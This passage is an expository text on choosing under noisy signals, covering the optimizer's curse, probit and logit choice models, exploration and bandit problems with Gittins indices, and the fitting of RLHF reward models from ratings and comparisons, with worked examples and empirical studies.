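where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. The integral adds up the possible values x of the largest error, weighted by how likely it is that one of the ten errors lands there and the other nine fall below it. The best-looking café therefore appears to be worth about 6.54, and she should expect to enjoy it 1.54 less than that. With three cafés the gap would be 0.85, and with thirty it would be 2.04.

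Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their figures for three options after finding an error in their simulation. In the corrected results below, the gap is the difference in true value between each option and the next, in units of the noise.

| Gap | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
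|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22.

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the problem is over-optimism, not bad decisions. He agrees with a reader that it resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the builder who bids lowest for a contract has probably underestimated the cost. He is right about the ten cafés, where correcting the signals changes what she expects but not where she eats. But when some signals are noisier than others, as with the first two cafés, taking the signals at face value can also lead her to choose the wrong café.

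Shrinkage removes the bias if her prior is accurate. Suppose she chooses among ten cafés whose true utilities vary with τ = 1, again with a noise of 1. The top signal averages 7.18. Here k is 0.5, so she should expect 6.09, which matches the average true utility of the cafés she picks. If she wrongly believed τ was 2, she would expect 6.74 and still be disappointed on average.

She can estimate τ from the signals themselves, because their variance should be about τ² + σ². If ten signals vary no more than they would from noise alone, the cafés are probably much alike, and she should shrink every signal almost to the average. *Hierarchical* Bayesian methods do this formally by estimating the true values and their spread together. Smith and Winkler propose such methods as a remedy, as do Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper.

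### What an onlooker sees

Suppose a decision maker faces the same two options many times and gets fresh signals each time. She has a reason for every choice, but her choices will vary with the signals. Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice* (2023), a set of lecture slides, explains this variation by a difference in information. The decision maker sees the signal but not the truth, while the analyst may know the truth but doesn't see the signal, so her choices look random to the analyst.

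The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. When someone judges which of two objects is heavier, each object produces a perceived weight, equal to its true weight plus a normal error, and the person picks the object that feels heavier. Economists apply the same model to utility and call it *probit*. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the chance of choosing A over B is

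P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√2))

The √2 is there because the comparison contains two errors. With the doctors worth 10 and 9 and a noise of 1, this gives Φ(0.71), or 76%.

Probit has no simple formula for three or more options. The *logit choice rule* does, because it assumes errors with a slightly different distribution, called the Gumbel:

P(i) = exp(β × u_i) / Σ_j exp(β × u_j)

The sum runs over all the options. The noise parameter β is inversely proportional to the spread of the errors. If an apple is worth 1 and a banana is worth 1.5, the decision maker chooses the banana half the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 2, and more than 99% of the time at β = 10. For two options, logit and probit are hard to tell apart. If β is set so that logit also gives 76% for the doctors, the two rules still differ by only about a percentage point when the gap between the doctors grows to 3.

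Both are *random utility* models, in which a person chooses the option whose utility plus random noise is highest. The noise can represent error, tastes that fluctuate from day to day, or differences between people when the data come from a crowd. An observer who sees only how often people choose each option can't tell which of these is the cause.

Steady choices also don't show that someone chooses well. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the randomness of a person's choices, her confidence and how well she does are in general unrelated. Suppose two women choose between pairs of jobs. In 80% of pairs the better job is better by 1, and in the rest it is better by 10. Ann always chooses correctly when the difference is small and guesses when it is large, while Beth does the reverse. Ann is right 90% of the time and Beth only 60%, so Ann can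 be more confident, and her choices vary less. But Ann loses an average of 1 per choice and Beth only 0.4. The paper also gives conditions under which the three measures move together. Logit meets these conditions, so an analyst who assumes logit rules out cases like Ann and Beth.

### Similar options and the Bayesian probit

The logit rule also ignores how similar the options are. Suppose someone picks an apple and a banana equally often, and is then offered a second, identical banana as well. Logit gives each option a one in three chance, so the apple's share falls from a half to a third. It would be more sensible for the apple to keep its half and the two bananas to split the other half. Probit can allow this if the errors for the two bananas are the same, because the person then rates them equally.

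No random utility model, however, allows a new option to make an old one *more* popular. If A has the highest perceived utility among three options, it also has the highest when one of the others is removed. Yet people sometimes break this rule. In the *attraction effect*, a buyer is torn between car A, which is more fuel-efficient, and car B, which is cheaper. The seller then shows her car C, which is also efficient but costs much more than either. She doesn't want C, but seeing it makes her more likely to buy A.

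Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, explains the effect as a sensible response to noisy signals. His model, the *Bayesian probit*, keeps the normal errors of ordinary probit, which may be correlated, but changes the choice rule. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest signal. If all signals are equally noisy and the errors for A and B have correlation r, the chance of choosing A from the pair is

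P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√(2(1 − r))))

When someone compares two options, correlated errors largely cancel, so a high correlation r makes the comparison easier. Natenzon interprets r as a measure of how similar the options are. For example, for a given difference in area, it is easier to see which of two triangles is larger when they have the same shape. Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo studied this effect with rectangles in 1969, and He and Natenzon (2024) use their data to measure how hard different comparisons are.

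The attraction effect arises because an easy comparison gives the buyer information about which option is best. Suppose she knows nothing about the three cars at first, so all six rankings are equally likely. A and C are both efficient and differ mainly in price, so she can see that A is better than C, but she can't tell how B compares with either. Three rankings remain: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. A is best in two of them and B in one, so she should choose A. With the café prior, knowing only that A beats C would raise A's expected utility to 5.56, lower C's to 4.44 and leave B's at 5.

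The same model can produce the *compromise effect*, a tendency to choose the middle option, such as a mid-priced camera over a basic and a professional one. The middle camera is fairly similar to both of the others, which are not similar to each other, so she can judge it more accurately and her estimate of it shrinks less toward the average. Because that estimate tends to lie further from the average, it is more often the highest of the three, but also more often the lowest.

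Suppose the cameras are equally good, the buyer's signals are very weak, and the errors for the middle camera have a correlation of 0.5 with those for each of the other two, whose errors are independent of each other. A buyer who follows the Bayesian probit then chooses the middle camera about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a buyer who chooses the camera with the highest signal.

### The frogs

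Natenzon tested the model on female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan had played the frogs recordings of three simulated males. Call B came at the fastest rate, but A had a more attractive sound. C was a decoy that sounded more attractive still but came at the slowest rate. In one test the frogs could hear C but not choose it. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, gives the results:

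| Calls on offer | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37% | 63% | – |
| B and C | – | 69% | 31% |
| A and C | 84% | – | 16% |
| A, B and C | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| A and B, with C only heard | 61% | 39% | – |

The frogs preferred B to A when they heard only those two, but A to B when they also heard C. Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs were irrational.

Natenzon notes that if B is the best call and C the worst, the frogs should have found it easiest to choose between B and C, but in the paired tests they chose more consistently between A and C. This suggests that A and C are easy to compare, and if so, adding C should make A more likely to be chosen, as it did with the cars. When the models are fitted to all five tests, the data are about 360 times as probable under the Bayesian probit as under the best random utility model. When fitted without the last test, the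 Bayesian probit predicts that 61% of frogs will choose A in that test, which matches the result, while ordinary probit and logit predict 46% and 49%.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the model has seven adjustable numbers (three utilities, three correlations and the precision of the signals), and the experiment gives only six independent percentages to fit. The prediction is stronger evidence, but it is a single percentage, and any explanation in which hearing C favours A would predict the right direction.

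Even if the model is right, the frogs that heard all three calls did worse by the model's own estimates, which rank B well above A. Correcting for noise improves choices on average across the males a frog might meet, but not in every trio an experimenter puts together.

Other explanations of the effect in people remain possible. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) models the attraction and compromise effects as results of how people gather evidence while they deliberate. *Fast then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019) reports an experiment in which the attraction effect was short-lived. This is consistent with Natenzon's model, in which the decoy matters less as information improves, but also with people starting from a quick rule of thumb and then reconsidering.

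### Taking signals at face value

An onlooker often can't tell from someone's choices whether that person corrects for noise. If the person has the same prior for two options and equally noisy signals about them, she makes the same choice either way. Correcting can change her choice when the signals are unequally noisy, as with the cafés, or when three options have correlated errors, as with the cameras.

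Danenberg and Spiegler (2025), in *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice*, study a chooser who never corrects for noise. They cite experiments and studies of online reviews in which people trust averages without paying enough attention to the number of observations. In one of their examples, a drinker would always enjoy beer B more than beer A, but has to judge from a limited memory of past drinks. She remembers each beer in proportion to how often she chooses it. She seldom drinks A, so she has few memories of it and her impression of it is noisy. She chooses A, the worse beer, only because her impressions are noisy.

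If q is how often she chooses B, t is how much better B is (in units of the noise in one drink) and n is the number of drinks she remembers, her habits settle where

q = Φ(t × √(n × q × (1 − q)))

With t = 1 and 30 remembered drinks, she chooses B 92.5% of the time. If she remembered 15 of each, she would choose it 99.7% of the time.

Someone who takes noisy signals at face value can sometimes choose better by ignoring small differences between them. *Precision May Harm* (Horan, Manzini and Mariotti, 2018) gives the example of a referee ranking two papers whose true quality is 5 and 3. She always scores the second paper correctly, but 10% of the time she mistakes the first for a 2 and ranks it below the second. A referee who makes the same errors but can't distinguish scores one point apart would call those cases a tie. If the editor settles ties by tossing a coin, the better paper comes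 first 95% of the time instead of 90%. Ignoring small differences helps here because the mistaken gap is only one point, while the correct gap is two. When the errors are symmetric or have the same distribution for both options, noticing smaller differences generally improves the choice.

Danenberg and Spiegler also consider a beer drinker who corrects for noise by using Bayes' rule and allowing for how many memories she has of each beer. Their calculations show that she can still settle into choosing one beer more often than the other, even when the two are equally good. This could happen if both beers are better than she expected beers to be. She shrinks her estimate of the familiar one less toward that expectation, so it tends to look better, and she keeps ordering it.

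## Trying options to find out whether you like them

The beer drinker gets evidence only about the beers she orders. For anyone who chooses repeatedly, each choice brings some enjoyment and may also provide information that improves later choices. An option that looks slightly worse today can therefore be the right one to pick.

### What a bite is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision maker expects to do by choosing after a signal than by choosing without it:

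value = E_s[max_d E(u(d) | s)] − max_d E(u(d))

Suppose a woman is choosing between an apple and a banana for lunch. The apple is worth 1 to her, and the banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise. Without tasting the banana, she would buy the apple, because the banana is worth only 0.9 on average. The stallholder offers her a free bite of banana, and her reaction to it correctly indicates the banana's value to her 70% of the time. With probability 0.46 she likes the bite and buys a banana, which is then worth 1.11 to her on average. Otherwise she buys the apple. Her expected value is 0.46 × 1.11 + 0.54 × 1 = 1.05, so the bite is worth 0.05 to her.

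If the signal from the bite is right with probability q, the bite is worth 0.5q − 0.3, which falls to zero at q = 0.6. Below that, the bite is worth nothing, even though it would still change her beliefs, because she would choose the apple whether or not she liked the bite.

Doubt about her tastes also affects how much ordinary facts are worth to her. Suppose she must pick one of two closed boxes, one holding carrot cake and the other sponge. If she knows which cake she likes, and values it at 1 and the other at 0, a look inside is worth 0.5. If she has no idea which she likes, a look is worth nothing, because she still wouldn't know which box to take. Houlding shows that doubt about tastes can also make a look worth more. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she values both cakes at 1 or that she values sponge at 2 and carrot at 0. A look is then worth 0.5, but it becomes worthless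 if she learns that she values them equally.

### Three lunches

Without the free bite, she can only taste a banana by having one for lunch. She has three lunches to come, and their utilities add up, so three apples give her a total of 3.

*Backward induction* solves problems like this by starting at the end. At the last lunch, a signal is no longer useful, so she should eat whichever fruit has the higher expected utility given what she has learned. Once she knows what she would eat at the last lunch in every situation, she can work out the best choice at the second lunch, and then at the first.

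Suppose a single banana would tell her the truth. She expects 0.9 from eating it. With probability 0.4 she discovers that she likes bananas and gets 1.5 from each of the other two lunches, and with probability 0.6 she goes back to apples:

0.9 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.3

She should start with the banana, although the apple is the better lunch on the first day.

Suppose each banana gives a signal that is right with probability q, and that q is above 0.6, so one good banana is enough to put bananas ahead. If she dislikes the first, she should eat apples from then on. A second banana couldn't help, because even a good one would only bring her back to the 0.4 she started with, and she would still choose an apple for the last lunch. If she likes the first, she should eat a second, and a third only if she likes the second too.

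The table gives what each case adds to her expected total, already multiplied by the probability that the case arises.

| Lunch | Signals so far | She eats | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | banana | 0.9 |
| Second | liked | banana | 0.3 + 0.3q |
| Second | disliked | apple | 0.4 + 0.2q |
| Third | liked, liked | banana | 0.3 − 0.6q + 0.9q² |
| Third | liked, disliked | apple | q − q² |
| Third | disliked | apple | 0.4 + 0.2q |

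The second row, for example, comes from 0.4 × q × 1.5 + 0.6 × (1 − q) × 0.5. Someone who likes bananas gets a good signal with probability q and enjoys the next banana at 1.5, while someone who doesn't gets a good signal with probability 1 − q and enjoys the next one at 0.5. Adding up the column gives

2.3 + 1.1q − 0.1q²

This is 3.3 when q is 1, as before, and 3.02 when q is 0.7. It equals 3 when q² − 11q + 7 = 0, which gives q = (11 − √93)/2 ≈ 0.68. If the signals are less reliable than that, she should stick to apples.

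Houlding divides the value of trying an option into the enjoyment it brings and the value of the information gained. If the woman in the example ate a banana, learned nothing and went back to apples, she would get 2.9. At q = 0.7 her plan is worth 3.021, so the information is worth 0.121, slightly more than the 0.1 she gives up by not having an apple. (The thesis gives the information's value as 0.1005, apparently because it uses 2.92 instead of 2.9.) If she learned nothing from the second banana, the plan would be worth exactly 3, the same as eating only apples.

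A trial is worth less the later it comes. If she waits until the second lunch, the information is worth only 0.05, and at the third it is worth nothing, but the banana still costs her 0.1 each time. With more lunches ahead of her, on the other hand, she can put up with worse signals:

| Lunches ahead | A trial pays if signals are right more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% of the time |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 64% |
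| 5 | 61% |

It is worth trying bananas to find out whether she likes them if each one gives her a signal more accurate than a coin toss and she has enough lunches left. She can become almost certain of her taste by eating a fixed number of bananas, and the benefit of being right grows with the number of lunches that remain.

Houlding gives a simple rule for a person who chooses between a banana and an apple at each lunch and needs only one taste to learn whether she likes bananas. An apple is worth 1 to her, and a banana is worth 2 if she likes them and 0 if she doesn't. With n lunches to come, she should start with a banana if her probability of disliking them is below n/(n + 1). With twenty lunches to come, she should try one even if she is 95% sure she will dislike it.

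Backward induction is difficult because it has to cover so many situations. In one of Houlding's examples, a manufacturer decides whether to fix two kinds of fault over only three periods. By the last period, there are 10,000 possible histories to consider. He calls this burden the greatest obstacle to using adaptive utility on real problems.

### When the signal will come anyway

Cyert and DeGroot claimed that a person who expects to learn about her tastes should choose differently today, even if today's choice has no effect on what she learns. Houlding thinks they were mistaken. Suppose a friend will serve the woman banana bread this evening, which will tell her for certain whether she likes bananas. Her second and third lunches will then be worth 2.4 together on average, whatever she has today. Starting with an apple gives a total of 3.4 and starting with a banana gives 3.3. She should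 therefore have the apple, just as she would if she expected to learn nothing, because having the banana today would teach her only what she will learn this evening anyway.

Houlding is right about cases like this one, where today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. But Cyert and DeGroot's claim holds when a choice is hard to undo. Suppose the stallholder offers her three apples paid for in advance, with a small gift that brings their total worth to 3.1. If she expected to learn nothing, she should accept, because buying day by day would be worth only 3. With the banana bread coming this evening, buying day by day is worth 3.4, so she should refuse. She would learn the same thing if she accepted, but she couldn't use it to decide which fruit to buy.

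Cooke bases a theory of learning tastes on choices like these. He considers a person's preferences between pairs, each made up of something to consume today and a menu to choose from tomorrow. In his example, Alice knows how she feels about the bus but has never taken an Uber, and she suspects the bus is better. If she takes the bus today, she doesn't mind committing to the bus tomorrow, say by buying a monthly pass. If she takes an Uber today, she would rather still have a choice tomorrow in case she loves it. Trying a rival service such as Lyft could have the same effect, if she thinks liking one means she would probably like the other.

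Cooke's definition of *experimentation* also comes from this example. If Alice will be walking to work from tomorrow, she takes the bus today. If she will face the choice between bus and Uber again, she takes the Uber. Her tastes are the same in both cases, and only the usefulness of the information differs. His axioms are conditions on preferences between such pairs, and someone who meets them values having c today and menu A tomorrow at

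W(c, A) = Σ_θ P(θ) × [u(c | θ) + δ × max_{a in A} E(u(a) | u(c))]

The first term in the brackets is today's enjoyment. The second is the best she can expect from tomorrow's menu once she knows exactly how much she enjoyed c, and δ is the weight she gives to tomorrow. To put the possible utility functions on one scale, Cooke assumes they all share a best and worst outcome, as Boutilier did. His model has only two periods and no noise, so we can use it to work out when she should start experimenting but not when she should give up.

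### Several unfamiliar options

Working backwards through every possible history soon becomes impractical when there are many fruits to try. Mathematicians call choosing which fruit to try next a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull next.

John Gittins found a shortcut for one version of the problem. It gives each arm a number, now called its *Gittins index*, which depends only on that arm. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the charge per play at which a gambler with only that arm would be indifferent between playing on and walking away. An equivalent definition is

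index = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted utility until she stops) / (expected discounted number of plays until she stops)

*Discounted* means that each play counts for less than the one before, by a constant factor. If she discounts this way and there is no last play, choosing the arm with the highest index at every step is optimal.

Suppose each lunch counts for 90% as much as the one before, and one taste reveals the truth. All the lunches after the first then have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The best stopping rule for the banana is to try one and continue only if she likes it, which gives an index of

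(0.9 + 0.4 × 1.5 × 9) / (1 + 0.4 × 9) = 6.3 / 4.6 ≈ 1.37

She can also try a mango, which is worth 3 to her with probability 0.1 and worth 0.5 otherwise. It averages only 0.75, but its index is (0.75 + 0.1 × 3 × 9) / (1 + 0.1 × 9), or about 1.82. The apple's index is 1, because she already knows what it is worth. She should therefore try the mango first, then the banana if the mango disappoints her, and eat apples only if both disappoint her, which is the reverse of the order of their averages. A small chance of an excellent fruit is worth testing because she can drop the fruit after one bad lunch but can eat it for years if it is good. Noise weakens this argument. If her signals about bananas are right only 70% of the time, the banana's index falls from 1.37 to 1.19.

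The shortcut fails if she can learn about one fruit by tasting another, as with Lyft and Uber, because the fruits then no longer have separate indices. It also fails in general when she has a fixed number of lunches. Even so, *The Gittins Index* (2025) surveys uses of the method that range from scheduling queues to *Bayesian optimization*, the search for the best setting of something that takes a lot of time or money to test.

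All of this needs a prior for fruits she has never tasted. Houlding suggests one based on the fruits she already knows. If she has tried ten, she could treat a new fruit as equally likely to take any of eleven places in her ranking, from above the best to below the worst. It has a 1 in 11 chance of becoming her favourite. After fifty fruits the chance would be 1 in 51, so she has less reason to try another as her experience grows.

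### Giving up too early, for good reasons

A decision maker can follow the best plan and still end up permanently wrong about what she likes. Suppose again that each lunch counts for 90% as much as the one before, the lunches never end, and a banana gives the right signal 70% of the time. The woman's best plan is to eat bananas until the bad ones outnumber the good ones, and then to eat apples for the rest of her life. Eating apples gives her no information about bananas, so she never has a reason to switch back.

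Suppose she is in fact someone who likes bananas, and let x be the chance that bad ones ever take the lead. Either the first is bad, with probability 0.3, or it is good and the bad ones must then gain two places, which has probability x². So

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The solution that applies is x = 3/7, so about 43% of people who like bananas would give them up for good. If each lunch counted for 99% as much as the one before, she should carry on until she had eaten four more bad bananas than good ones, and the figure would fall to (3/7)⁴, or 3.4%. Patience makes permanent mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The opposite mistake, overrating an option, corrects itself, as it did for the shoppers with the invented fruit.

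The economist Michael Rothschild obtained a result of this kind in 1974. In his model, a shop tries out prices to learn which earns more, but may settle on the wrong one after a run of bad luck. Later work extended the result to much wider ranges of actions, and Brezzi and Lai showed in 2000 that discounting leads to incomplete learning in bandit problems with many arms. These learners all reason correctly, but they stop experimenting because their mistaken beliefs imply that another trial isn't worthwhile.

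A person can also choose consistently before she knows anything about what she likes. Gossner and Kuzmics (2018), in *Preferences under ignorance*, consider someone who knows nothing about her payoffs and learns them only after making a large number of choices. If she will have an outside option once she learns them, it is optimal for her to choose from the start as though she strictly ranked all the alternatives.

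### Testing who keeps trying

Delaney and colleagues worked out which of her own tastes a sensible person will never discover. In their theory, she learns exactly how much she likes a good by consuming it, but she has to consume a minimum amount, which they call a nibble. Without this minimum, trying a good would require no sacrifice, so she would try everything. With it, she eventually tries any good that looks better than her usual choice, but she may never try one that looks worse. This is more likely if she is impatient, poor, risk-averse or near the end of her life, or if the good is rare, expensive or only available in large amounts.

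Greater uncertainty about an option can make it more tempting to try after a poor first impression, because that impression is more likely to be wrong. If the first impression was good, greater uncertainty can make the option less tempting to someone who dislikes risk.

Delaney and colleagues varied several of these factors in their online experiment with invented fruits. Each of the ten fruits was in the shop in a quarter or half of the rounds on average. Shoppers could buy three or six items per round, for 10 or 20 rounds.

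| At the end | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Had tried every fruit better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Share of possible earnings in the last round | 90.7% | 95.4% |

The earnings are less impressive than they look, because a shopper who bought only bread would have earned at least 81% of the maximum. Bread was worth 65 points, and no fruit was worth more than 80.

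Most of the predictions held. People with larger budgets were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have tried any given fruit, and fruits that were in the shop more often were about 11 percentage points more likely to have been tried. Large errors in the initial guesses encouraged people to try unpromising fruits and discouraged them from trying promising ones. In the longer sessions, people's final guesses for fruits they never tried were on average 15 points too low.

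The data also separate reasonable stopping from giving up too soon. In the 20-round sessions, 33% of people tried every fruit that looked better than bread but missed at least one that really was better. They had no reason to try more unless they valued information. Only 12% missed a better fruit despite also trying every one that a far-sighted shopper could have thought worth testing. So even very thorough exploration would have left some people wrong, but most of those who missed a better fruit could have justified looking further.

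Ignorance explains only part of the lost earnings, because in 21% of choices people bought something they had already tried when something else they had tried was available and worth more. Most of these mistakes were small. The theory also predicts that people with 20 rounds ahead of them will explore more at the start than people with 10, but in the first round they explored less.

### Detergents and ulcer drugs

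Outside the laboratory, researchers can't set anyone's true tastes, so they must infer from purchases how people learn what they like. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane did this with supermarket scanner data on detergent in their 1996 paper *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In their model, each wash and each advertisement gives the shopper a noisy signal of a brand's quality, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

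Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, explain how such a shopper compares a new brand with a familiar one. She adds a *gain from trial* to the new brand's expected utility:

G = E[future utility | buys new] − E[future utility | buys old]

For the banana at the first of three lunches, G is the 0.121 found earlier. The gain is always positive if she looks ahead, so it makes unfamiliar brands more attractive. Risk aversion makes them less attractive, because she is less certain of what they will give her. Shoppers should switch brands often if the gain from trial outweighs risk aversion, and stay loyal if it doesn't.

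Erdem and Keane estimated that detergent buyers are risk-averse about quality, which puts them off brands they don't know. Their Bayesian model predicted purchases better than standard formulas that give more weight to recent purchases. A version of the model in which shoppers look ahead fitted the data better than one in which they consider only the current purchase, but the two gave similar estimates. The detergent data are therefore good evidence that shoppers learn from experience, but weaker evidence that they buy things *in order to* learn.

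Ching and colleagues acknowledge how much these conclusions depend on the model. Purchase records alone can't show separately how much customers gain from trying a product and how much they dislike risk, because a loyal customer may not be very curious or may be very cautious. She may also be buying out of habit, or already have enough detergent at home.

Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, followed 34,972 patients in Rome who took anti-ulcer drugs between 1990 and 1992. Different drugs suit different patients, and neither doctor nor patient knows in advance which will work best. Among patients whose treatment lasted eight prescriptions, 10% changed drugs at the second prescription and 3.1% at the fourth, but the rate rose to 8.8% at the fifth. We would expect early switching if patients were experimenting, and later switching if they had learned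 that a drug didn't suit them, but the percentages alone can't prove either explanation.

In their fitted model, a single prescription removes more than two thirds of a patient's initial uncertainty. In simulations, patients who learned by experience did almost as well as patients who knew each drug's effects on them from the start. It helps that the doctor's diagnosis narrows the choice before the first pill, that the model has only five drugs, and that a patient in pain has good reason to notice whether the pain stops. Someone choosing a career has few of these advantages.

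In the drug study, as with the detergents, the buyer knows what they want but is uncertain how well the product works. The math of learning would be the same if the buyer were uncertain about their own tastes.

### Is there such a thing as trial aversion?

Some people turn down new things even when they have good reason to try them. Houlding proposes the term *trial aversion* for a reluctance to choose options whose worth depends on unknown tastes, by analogy with risk aversion. He defines it by comparing two quantities. One is the option's utility at the average value of θ, and the other is its average utility over all values of θ. The decision maker is trial-averse about an option r if

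u(r | E[θ]) > E[u(r | θ)]

She is trial-seeking if the inequality is reversed, and trial-neutral if the two sides are equal. He also gives a measure of strength, −u″/u′, which is the standard measure of risk aversion with derivatives taken with respect to θ instead of money.

In his example, an apple is worth 1 and a banana is worth ln(θ/2) + 1. θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, meaning that she prefers apples, is indifferent or prefers bananas, respectively. At the average θ of 2, the banana is worth 1, but its average utility is only 0.90. She is therefore trial-averse by the definition, and she takes the apple.

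The trouble is that 1, 2 and 3 are only labels for three possible tastes. Suppose someone else describes the same woman using the label ln(θ/2) + 2 instead:

| | Prefers apples | Indifferent | Prefers bananas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houlding's θ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| New label | 1.31 | 2 | 2.41 | 1.90 |
| Banana's utility | 0.31 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.90 |

With the new labels, a banana's utility is the label minus 1. At the average label of 1.90 its utility is 0.90, the same as the average utility, so she is now trial-neutral. Other labels would make her trial-seeking. Changing the labels doesn't change her possible tastes, their probabilities or her lunch, so trial aversion in this sense depends on the labels and not on her. Risk aversion doesn't have this problem, because £200 is twice £100 however anyone describes it. The definition could still be useful if θ had a natural unit, such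 as how much money a mug is worth to her.

After relabelling, she still has enough reason to choose the apple. The banana averages 0.90 because she would lose more by disliking it than she would gain by liking it. A real aversion to trials would have to appear even when the averages were equal. If a banana and an apple both averaged 1, adaptive utility would make her indifferent for a single lunch, and she would prefer the banana if she could use what she learned at later lunches. Someone who still insisted on the apple would be showing the kind of caution that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe, which relabelling could not remove.

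Houlding interprets the detergent buyers' loyalty as trial aversion. That estimate depends on a definite scale for quality, but the scale comes partly from assuming that the signals have normal errors. Ching and colleagues note that if shoppers were fully informed, nobody could separate their degree of risk aversion from the choice of scale.

He also suggests that people may become more trial-averse with age. That may be true, but older people could also try fewer new things without any change in attitude because, as in the example of the three lunches, they have fewer occasions left to use what they learn. In the fruit experiment, chance determined how many rounds each person had. By the tenth round, people with 10 rounds had tried fewer of the available fruits than people with 20.

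## Inferring values from ratings and comparisons

A machine that chooses on people's behalf has to work out what they like from their feedback. The usual method is to collect people's judgments of a sample of outcomes and fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate any outcome, including ones nobody has judged yet. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, for example, chatbot developers train a neural network to predict people's judgments of a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that the network scores highly.

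The feedback is usually a rating, such as 7 out of 10, or a comparison, such as "the first answer is better". Both are noisy, and what a reward model can learn from them depends on where the noise comes from.

### Fitting a model to ratings

A simple model of ratings is

rating = true value + rater's offset + noise

The offset is how generous the rater is. Suppose tea is worth 6 and coffee 5, a strict rater has an offset of −1, and a generous rater has an offset of +1. Ignoring noise, if the strict rater scores only tea and the generous one only coffee, tea gets 5 and coffee gets 6, so coffee wrongly ranks higher. If the strict rater also scores coffee, she gives it 4. That is 2 less than the generous rater gave it, so her 5 for tea is equivalent to a 7 from him, and tea ranks higher.

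With many raters, a computer looks for the values and offsets that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. Adding 1 to every value and subtracting 1 from every offset would not change the predicted ratings, but this ambiguity is harmless because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary.

Offsets don't solve the scale problem, which arises here between people rather than between possible tastes. If one rater uses only scores from 4 to 6 and another uses the whole range, rescaling both sets of scores to the same range makes them comparable only if the two people's preferences are equally strong.

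### Fitting a model to comparisons

A rater who compares tea with coffee applies the same offset to both, so it cancels out. The standard model of comparisons, called *Bradley-Terry*, is the logit choice rule for two options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two options. The formula has no separate β because each score is β times the option's utility.

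The computer fits the scores by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, the sum of −ln P(the choice the rater made) over all the comparisons. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee 8 times in 10.

| Gap between the scores | Predicted chance of tea | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.93 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.13 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 5.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.49 |

The best gap between the scores for tea and coffee is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, where the predicted chance of choosing tea matches the observed 80%. Training approaches this gap in small steps. Each comparison raises the chosen option's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the option that wasn't chosen. At a gap of 1.39, eight choices of tea widen the gap by 0.2 each and two choices of coffee narrow it by 0.8 each, so the changes cancel out. When the options are a chatbot's answers, changing the network to raise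 one answer's score also raises the scores of similar answers, so the model can score new ones.

Comparisons have to link all the options. If raters compare drinks only with drinks and cakes only with cakes, the data can't show whether any cake is better than any drink.

### When scoring beats comparing

Ratings seem to contain more information than comparisons, because two ratings show which item is higher and by how much, while a comparison shows only which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. On average, half the workers gave numerical answers and half compared pairs of items. The team converted the numerical answers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups.

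| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
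| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing items was faster and more accurate than rating them in every task. The likely reason is that people don't compare two things by first giving each a number, so asking for numbers adds noise. Taglines and search results have no right answers, so their "errors" are rates of disagreement between workers, and the gap between the methods is small for those tasks. The last two columns show median times for the whole task.

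A comparison still gives only a yes or no, so fewer errors don't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated values shrinks at the same rate with more data under both methods, so which method is better depends on how noisy each one is, not on the number of judgments. When they estimated values from five workers at a time, comparisons gave about half the squared error for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and slightly less for piano notes. Scoring gave slightly less error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference is tiny compared with the variation between runs.

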